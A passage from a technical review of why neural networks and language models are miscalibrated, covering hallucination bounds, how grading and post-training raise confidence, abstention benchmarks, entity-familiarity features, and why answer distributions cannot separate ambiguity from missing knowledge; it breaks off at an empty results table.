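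They then tested the networks on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs gathered by the original procedure. The older networks' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051, while the recent networks' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but less in the recent one. Such a rise brings a network that starts out underconfident closer to calibration. On ImageNet-A, the older networks became extremely overconfident, while the recent networks' ECE hardly changed. ResNet-50's result there is inflated because its own errors determined which photographs were included. ImageNet-V2 was not filtered this way, so it is the fairer comparison.

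Underconfidence on familiar images also explains how temperature scaling can backfire. Suppose a network is 80% confident and 90% accurate, and the correction raises its confidence to 90%. If blurred images then reduce accuracy to 80% but leave confidence unchanged, the uncorrected network is calibrated and the corrected one is 10 points overconfident. This happened with EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two most severe levels of image corruption. ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer tended to be overconfident from the start, and corrections fitted on ordinary photographs still helped them on both shifted collections.

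The advantage of the recent networks did not extend to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT, along with two older networks, on images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. Calibration error rose with classification error for every network, as in older studies. They infer that the robustness on photographs came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, not from the networks' design, although they did not vary the two separately. If they are right, the shifted photographs were never very unfamiliar to the recent networks.

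## Why training leaves models overconfident on unfamiliar questions

Overconfidence grows on unfamiliar questions mainly because accuracy falls while confidence stays high. Training accounts for much of this. Pretraining makes errors about rare facts almost unavoidable, but it leaves token probabilities fairly well calibrated. Post-training then raises those probabilities without a matching gain in accuracy. Two other explanations apply specifically to unfamiliar questions. A model may recognize a name without having learned the fact, and a network may produce extreme scores on inputs far from its training data.

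### Errors from pretraining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are drawn at random from a set $E$ of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

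$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of true and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a calibration gap. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cutoff with how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

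The model can make two kinds of error on the test. If a false statement passes the cutoff, the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes generate it. If true statements fall below the cutoff, a calibrated model still gives all statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as they have in the data. The true ones together have a probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, since each has at most $1/|E|$, so the rest of the total goes to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

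A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so the ratio $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. If the training data don't contain the date, the model can't distinguish it from the other 364. The model then does badly on the test, and the inequality implies that it will also generate wrong dates.

A related result concerns facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 birds that someone logs belong to species logged only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Facts seen once similarly indicate how many facts the training data lack. For arbitrary facts with no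 pattern to learn, the bound is

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%, where $s$ is the number of facts seen once divided by the number of training examples $N$, and $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples and $s=20\%$, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% minus the calibration gap. With one million examples it is only about 8%, because the allowance for chance is larger.

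These results explain why models make errors, but a model can make errors without being overconfident. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is wrong 364 times out of 365, yet it is perfectly calibrated. The inequality even depends on calibration, since a larger $\delta$ weakens the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

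They also explain why pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln \hat p(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat p(x)$ is the model's probability for text $x$. Suppose the model gives too much total probability to the statements above the cutoff. Scaling those probabilities down by the same factor, and the others up, would lower the loss. The slope of the loss under this rescaling has size $\delta$, so $\delta$ is zero at a minimum of the loss. This suggests why pretrained models tend to be calibrated, although the argument covers a single cutoff and ECE covers all confidence levels.

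Missing facts are only one cause of error in this framework. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so the error came from a poor method rather than a missing fact. Distribution shift is another cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier is rare in training data, so a model may give the answer to the more familiar version of the riddle. Their framework leaves out ambiguity, because it defines errors by the prompt and response alone. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones doesn't count as an error.

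### How grading rewards guesses

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Only WildBench gives partial credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests favor models that always guess.

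They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive exactly when $p>t$, so answering helps only above the stated threshold. The table shows the results for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

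| Threshold $t$ | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at $p=60\%$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The calculation explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it does not by itself explain why their confidence is too high. On a test that grades only the answer, adding "I'm 30% sure" does not change the score.

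Rewarding only correct answers can distort token probabilities. Suppose that, given what a model has learned in training, three answers to a question have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being correct. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model assigns them those probabilities. If developers then use reinforcement learning and give one point per correct answer, sampling in those proportions scores $0.40^2+0.35^2+0.25^2=0.345$ on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.40. The reward therefore drives the first answer's probability toward 100%, although that answer is still right only 40% of the time. Developers often limit this effect by penalizing departures from the starting model.

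Training on human ratings can have a similar effect. It usually relies on a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not the responses are correct.

### Calibration before and after post-training

An early comparison in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but much less so after reinforcement learning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *The Alignment Paradox*, using the pretrained ("base") and post-trained ("chat") versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and measured confidence as the geometric mean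 of the answer's token probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat | Wrong among answers with at least 95% confidence, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52% → 42% | 0.10 → 0.38 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% → 38% | 0.04 → 0.40 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 46% | 0.02 → 0.26 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 58% → 48% | 0.02 → 0.26 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51% → 43% | 0.07 → 0.37 | 4% → 23% |

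Unlike the chat models, the base models were right about as often as their highest confidence implied. Huang and colleagues emphasize the more dramatic 10- to 35-fold rise in errors made with at least 95% confidence. Part of that rise occurred because the chat models gave more answers at that confidence level. Qwen3 8B, for example, gave 1,935 such answers as a base model and 6,908 as a chat model. The shares in the last column separate this effect from the loss of reliability.

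The increase in ECE came mostly from higher confidence and partly from lower accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points while mean confidence rose from about 55% to about 72%. The confident errors were concentrated on little-known subjects, with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. In 68% of these cases, the chat models repeated the same wrong answer when the researchers drew ten new samples.

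Chat models also receive questions in a different format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. To measure the format's effect, Huang and colleagues gave three chat models the same plain prompts as the base models. Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 864 as a chat model with the plain prompt, and 1,630 with the chat format. The changed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) therefore account for 51% of the increase, and the format accounts for the rest. The weights account for 34% of the increase in Qwen3 8B and 15% in Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues write that the weights explain most of the increase, but their counts support this only for Mistral, and only by a narrow margin.

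The format may matter because it marks an answer as the model's own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. It also argues that calibration gets worse because developers optimize what they measure and mostly do not measure calibration.

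Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of post-training, could plausibly explain the change in weights. It uses pairs of responses, one of which people or another model preferred, and widens the difference between the scores the model gives them. The standard objective improves whenever this difference grows, even if the model has learned nothing that would support the preferred response. Because softmax is exponential, moderate differences in raw token scores produce near-certainty. With only two candidate tokens, a lead of 4 points gives the higher-scoring token a probability of 98%. Huang and colleagues examined confident errors in Mistral 7B layer by layer and found that the wrong token's lead was near zero through most of the network and exceeded 4 points in the last 15% of layers.

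They tested the mechanism by capping the score difference at a level that depends on how uncertain the model's output is. After several passes over the training data, the cap reduced Mistral 7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO, while its results on general reasoning tests stayed about the same. Unlimited growth in score differences therefore seems to cause some confident errors, but most of them remained with the cap in place.

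DPO is probably not the only training stage responsible for overconfidence. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that overconfidence follows both instruction tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and training on human ratings. Its method uses the base model to correct the chat model's confidence, which makes sense only if post-training has damaged calibration that the base model still has.

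### Changing the reward

If the reward causes overconfidence, a reward that depends on confidence should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5 7B. After reasoning, the model gave an answer and a confidence $q$, and it received

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. With 80% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. With 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

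A model can't exploit this reward by giving obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence, even though its confidence would then be perfectly accurate. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence is $q=p$, and the expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the second term were the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of at most −0.31, while a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

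Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
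|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward worked very well on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, it halved the base model's expected calibration error, while the ordinary reward increased it. The two trained models started from the same weights, so this is good evidence that the choice of reward matters. The reward may not explain the whole difference, though, because the calibrated model also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score.

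The table also shows that the incentive account explains only part of the overconfidence, because the base model was already far too confident. If its confidence was too high in every bin, its mean stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 93% on both HotpotQA and the other tasks. Training with the ordinary reward added about 7 points, bringing the mean to about 100% on both. The AUROC was then 0.50, so the percentages were no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Pretraining may calibrate a model's token probabilities, but that doesn't guarantee that the percentages the model writes are calibrated.

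### Reasoning models that answer the unanswerable

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers also produced the first widely used reasoning models, so if the incentive account is right, these models should guess more and abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Saying "I don't know", asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing all counted as abstaining. A smaller model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

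Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the chat models they came from, even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then calculated with it. Allowing one of them, s1.1, to reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

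This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it may appear, because both models learned mainly by imitating reasoning written by other models. A better test uses Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, and the next stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, reduced it. The incentive account predicts this pattern.

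DPO therefore appears to increase abstention in one study and overconfidence in the other. These findings are compatible because Kirichenko and colleagues measured whether a model declines to answer, while Huang and colleagues measured its token probabilities when it does answer. A model can learn from examples to decline certain kinds of question and still become overconfident when it answers others.

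The type of question mattered too. During supervised fine-tuning, Tülu became much less likely to abstain when the context lacked a necessary detail, as in the dog's case. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included few such questions. So a model can learn to say "I don't know" about unknown facts without learning to ask for missing details.

The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it also read the models' intermediate reasoning, but the final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems in their internal states but fail to abstain. If so, part of the problem is how the model turns its internal signals into an answer. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention. This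 supports that view, although they doubt that prompting teaches a model to reason about uncertainty.

### Familiar names and unknown facts

A model may also answer confidently because it recognizes the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that are active almost only on known entities and others that are active almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One "unknown" feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented film title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

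To test whether these features influence answers, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its internal state as it ran. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise refused to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

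The features also affected how the model retrieved facts. Certain attention heads, parts of the network that copy information from one token to another, carry an entity's attributes to the place where the answer begins. These heads drew less on the names of unknown entities, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw even less on names, including those of known entities. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused an existing recognition mechanism, because the autoencoders came from the base model but the features controlled refusals in the chat model.

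This mechanism could fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. A model trained on many texts about an artist may not have learned when the artist commissioned a particular work. If recognizing the name suppresses refusal, the model will guess. Kandpal and colleagues' frequency counts are consistent with this, since joint mentions of a question's subject and answer predicted accuracy better than mentions of the subject did.

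In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) compared recognition with knowledge more directly, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state before it answers, separated real from invented entities with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 in the largest model of each of four families. Part of that success may come from the spelling of the invented names, because a classifier that used only the letters in the names reached 0.79.

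Models could recognize an entity without knowing facts about it. The probe for recognition had an AUROC of 0.86 on Qwen3 14B, yet the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real entities. It never refused in 1,600 answers, and neither did the largest models from the Polish families Bielik and PLLuM. For Bielik 11B, familiarity still predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy.

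Gemma 4 12B was the only one of the four models that refused. Steering it toward "familiar" reduced refusals on questions about 42 unknown athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent but invented biographies. Steering it toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals on questions about 42 well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Without steering, the model refused more than half of the questions about people but only 3% of those about cities, so its refusals also reflect a learned tendency to avoid biographies.

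When asked which names they recognize, models also seem to report how famous a name is in general, rather than what they know about it. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) had models choose which of two names they recognized better, and ranked the names from those choices. The rankings correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a panel of 36 models knew each name, but at about 0 with the facts the model itself could state. However, the models almost always ranked a name they knew above an invented one.

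The steering experiments show that familiarity signals can cause a model to answer or refuse, but they provide less evidence about how confident it is. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly. No experiment here measured how much of a model's calibration error comes from mistaking familiarity for knowledge.

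### Extrapolation far from the training data

Some networks give near-certain predictions for inputs that are nothing like their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common type of classifier, built from linear steps and ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. These classifiers divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a linear function in each.

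Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually $\alpha x$ stays within one region, where the score of each class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k,$$

with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. For almost every $x$, one class has the steepest slope, so its lead over the others grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 100%. If two classes have slopes of 2 and 1 and no offsets, the first has a probability of 73% at $\alpha=1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=10$. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. Dividing the scores by 10 only means that $\alpha$ must be ten times as large.

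The result applies to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Language models are even further from its assumptions. Their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be scaled up indefinitely. Attention isn't piecewise linear, and a normalization step before the final scores limits the size of the internal state and therefore the differences between scores.

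The theorem does imply, more generally, that softmax can give an option a probability near 100% even when nothing in the training data supports any of the options, because it only compares their scores. But high confidence on little-known subjects is not inevitable. Huang and colleagues found that the base models, which have the same architecture as the chat models, gave mostly low probabilities to their wrong answers. However, the questions were about obscure facts and written in ordinary sentences, so the results do not show how base models behave on text unlike anything in pretraining.

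### Which causes are specific to unfamiliar questions

Post-training and its rewards raise confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. Even a uniform rise can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy on harder questions, because accuracy is lower there. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward stated about 100% confidence almost everywhere, so its overconfidence grew because its accuracy fell from 63% on HotpotQA to 54% on the other tasks.

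When facts are rare or absent in pretraining, accuracy falls specifically on unfamiliar questions, but this causes overconfidence only if something else keeps confidence high. Confidence could stay high because the model mistakes familiarity with a subject for knowledge of the answer. This would affect a narrower group of questions, those with a well-known subject and an obscure answer, and should happen less with names the model has never encountered. Extrapolation would be the cause most specific to unfamiliar questions, but the evidence for it comes from image classifiers, and the proof does not extend to language models.

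Training against overconfidence can change this division. After training with the calibration reward, the model's ECE was 0.03 on the training task and 0.21 on the others. So once developers have corrected a model's confidence on familiar questions, most of the remaining calibration error may be on unfamiliar ones.

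## Why a model's answers alone cannot reveal the source of its uncertainty

Suppose someone asks a model the same question thousands of times and counts how often each answer comes up, treating different wordings of an answer as one. The result is the model's answer distribution, which semantic entropy and agreement among samples both summarize. Even a perfect record of this distribution does not, in general, show whether the question had several valid answers, the model lacked the fact, or the question came from an unfamiliar source. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves part of this mathematically and tests it on real models.

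### Two parts of total uncertainty

Tomov and colleagues compare the model's answer distribution $p$ with a true answer distribution $p^*$. If a question has one right answer, $p^*$ gives that answer a probability of 100%. If several answers are valid, $p^*$ divides the probability among them. Their example is which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible but not equally likely. They call this ambiguity, but they exclude questions that a clarification would settle, so they are studying output variability.

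They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which has two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{CE(p^*,p)}=\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p^*(y)}_{H(p^*)}+\underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{KL(p^*\|p)}$$

The first part, $H(p^*)$, is the entropy of the true distribution. It is aleatoric, since no improvement to the model can reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is epistemic. It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only if the two match. Both parts are measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

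The table applies the formula to a model that divides its probability between two answers.

| Model's split | What is true | $H(p^*)$ | KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Both answers are equally valid | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50/50 | Only one is right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95/5 | Only the favoured answer is right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 95/5 | Only the other answer is right | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
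| 95/5 | Both answers are equally valid | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.52 |

The model is perfect in the first row and guessing in the second, but its answers, entropy and total uncertainty look the same in both. In the three rows with a 95/5 split, the entropy of the model's answers is always 0.20 nats, but the model's error ranges from 0.05 to 3 nats.

Ambiguity in the stricter sense can produce the same even split. Suppose half the people who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the country and half mean the American state. If $p^*$ describes what people mean, a model that answers "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" half the time has a KL of 0. But each person wants only one of the two cities, so half of them will get the wrong one even though the KL is 0.

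### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

Many studies have found that semantic entropy predicts errors well. Tomov and colleagues explain that this is because most of those studies used questions with a single right answer. For such a question, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the KL divergence is $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$, so it depends only on the probability the model gives the right answer.

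High entropy then guarantees a real error. Suppose there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.61, which is the entropy of a 70/30 split. Neither answer, including the right one, can have more than 70% of the probability, so the KL divergence is at least $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36.

Low entropy comes with a weaker guarantee, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. If the entropy is at most about 0.20, the top answer has at least 95% of the probability. The error is at most 0.05 if that answer is right and at least 3.0 if it is wrong. Because confident mistakes are so costly, a model with a low average loss cannot make many of them. Writing $\gamma$ for the smallest probability that the top answer can have (here 0.95) and $\bar{\mathcal L}$ for the average of $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$ over all questions, the guarantee is

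$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{low entropy})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\bar{\mathcal L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(\text{low entropy})}.$$

The two results jointly imply that entropy and error rise and fall together, as long as each question has one right answer and the model performs well on average.

A similar argument applies to ensembles, in which several models answer the same question. Their disagreement, measured as mutual information, cannot exceed the entropy of their average prediction. Strong disagreement therefore implies high entropy, which implies a real error in the average prediction.

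### The guarantee after a distribution shift

The guarantee for low-entropy answers depends on the average loss over a set of questions, not on the loss for any one answer. Tomov and colleagues do not apply their theorem to distribution shift, but an example shows how the guarantee would weaken. Suppose a model assigns at least 95% probability to its top answer on 80% of questions. If its average loss is 0.1, at least $1-0.1/(3.0\times0.8)$, or 96%, of those confident answers are right. If the model then receives unfamiliar questions and is confident just as often, but its average loss is 1.5, the bound drops to about 37%. Above an average loss of about 2.4, the theorem guarantees nothing.

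For example, a model that assigns 95% to one of two answers on every question has an average loss of 0.1 if it is wrong on just under 2% of questions, and 1.5 if it is wrong on about half.

With a bound of 37%, the theorem no longer rules out that most confident answers are wrong, but it doesn't show that they are. To find out which bound applies, the user needs the average loss on the new questions, which can't be calculated without the right answers. Two users can see the same 95/5 split, one on a familiar question and the other on an unfamiliar one, and have very different reasons to trust it.

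Concept shift is an even clearer case. Suppose a model whose data end in 2023 assigns 95% probability to the answer that 20 countries use the euro and 5% to the answer 21. Its log loss was 0.05 nats until the end of 2025 and has been 3.0 since Bulgaria joined, although the model itself did not change. Reading its internal state would not have revealed that the correct answer had changed either, because the model still computes the same state from the same question.

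### No function of the answers separates the parts

When questions may have several valid answers, even a low average loss does not make entropy reliable, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no other calculation on the model's answer distribution $p$ can replace it. Any $p$ over $K$ possible answers is compatible with two cases. In one, the true distribution equals $p$, so the KL divergence is 0. In the other, the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely. That answer has a probability of at most $1/K$, so the KL divergence is at least $\ln K$. Any score calculated from $p$ alone, such as entropy or the number of different answers, is the same in both cases and so cannot distinguish them.

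The proof shows that both worlds are possible, but they may not be equally common. If a developer knows what kind of questions users ask, the spread of answers can still be informative. Tomov and colleagues give the example of questions whose answers are all equally valid. The error can then be calculated exactly from $p$, and low entropy indicates a large error, the reverse of the usual reading. With two valid answers, a 50/50 split has no error, while a 95/5 split has an error of 0.83. The obstacle is therefore not knowing which questions have several valid answers.

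The proof also doesn't cover methods that use information besides the answers. For example, a system can infer from the wording of "Name one princess in *Frozen*" that more than one answer is acceptable.

Ensembles provide some additional information, but not enough to identify the source of the uncertainty. Suppose one model always answers "metformin" and another always answers "sulfonylureas". Their disagreement is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers. Their average prediction is a 50/50 split, which is exactly right if the two drugs are equally valid answers. Strong disagreement therefore does not imply that the average is wrong. It does show that at least one of the models has the wrong distribution, because they cannot both match the true one.

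### Testing the theory with counts from Wikipedia

Testing these claims on real models requires the true distribution of answers to each question, which Tomov and colleagues estimated by counting the Wikipedia passages that support each answer. They took questions from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and rewrote them so that each asked for one answer. They then searched 65 million short passages from English Wikipedia for those that mentioned both the question's keyword and a valid answer, and used a language model to check whether each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the estimated true distribution is 35%, 36% and 28%. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

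The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Each model's distribution was estimated from thirty samples per question, and this estimate was used to calculate its KL divergence from the true distribution. The test measured how often an uncertainty score ranks two questions in the same order as the KL divergence does. As with AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table shows the range across models.

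| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely answer text | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

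Every score worked well on TriviaQA, where each question was treated as having one right answer, and much worse on the other two datasets. Iterative prompting adds a possible answer to the prompt and measures whether the model changes its own. It failed too, although it was designed for questions with several valid answers. On the questions with the highest true entropy, many scores even ranked errors in the wrong order, as the example of the two equally valid answers would suggest.

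The contrast was stronger in larger models. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the valid answers, so their guesses vary widely and the variation does indicate an error. A larger model is more likely to have learned several valid answers, so variation among its answers is more often harmless. If this explanation is right, semantic entropy becomes less useful for detecting errors on questions with several valid answers as models learn more.

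### Do the counts stand in for the truth?

One objection to the experiment is that being mentioned twice as often on Wikipedia does not make an answer twice as likely to be correct. Tomov and colleagues justify using the counts by noting that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training data, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models' answer probabilities would approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

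They first recounted the answers in two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile. For the base version of Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.55 on MAQA* with the Wikipedia counts and 0.55 and 0.53 with the other two. They then treated the counts as noisy evidence and averaged over many plausible true distributions, which reduced the scores further, to 0.50 on MAQA* and 0.56 on AmbigQA*. So the results do not depend on one corpus or on exact counts, although using any of the three corpora assumes that frequency in text is the right standard.

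That assumption affects what counts as an error. A model that always answers "fuel" to the fire triangle question is always right, but its KL divergence is more than 1.8 nats because it never mentions heat or oxygen, and Tomov and colleagues assign each missing answer a probability of 0.01. A model that splits its probability evenly between a right and a wrong answer has an error of only 0.69 nats. The instruction-tuned models had zero entropy on most questions in both new datasets, meaning that they repeated a single answer. Part of the poor result therefore comes from penalizing behaviour that would not bother a user. The proof does not depend on the counts.

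*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* estimates that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, the comparison dataset, are ambiguous too. Removing them would probably raise the TriviaQA scores and make the contrast larger.

The same work tests more directly whether the spread of answers reveals ambiguity. It drew ten samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B and applied twelve measures, including semantic entropy, the number of different answers and the gap between the two most likely ones. It then checked how well each measure separated the AmbigQA questions that people had labelled ambiguous from those they had labelled clear. Every measure had an AUROC within 0.05 of chance. The model's internal state separated the questions better, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, so the labels alone do not explain the failure.

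However, *The Role of Ambiguity* cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, who created MAQA, which found that entropy and agreement among samples still indicated model uncertainty when questions had several answers. Tomov and colleagues point out that the study used a different task, in which models had to list all the valid answers in one response. A model that knows them all can give the same complete list every time, so variation between lists is more likely to indicate missing knowledge.

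### The same question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* doesn't need a true distribution because it marks each answer right or wrong. Each of its 539 matched triplets contains three versions of a question: one with a single answer, one with several answers and one that is ambiguous. For the ambiguous version, a request for clarification counts as right and any definite answer counts as wrong.

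The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which reflects how quickly the accuracy of the remaining answers rises as answers are removed, starting with the most uncertain. A ratio of 1 means the method removes the wrong answers first, and 0 means it does no better than removing answers at random. The table gives averages over five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

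| Method | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
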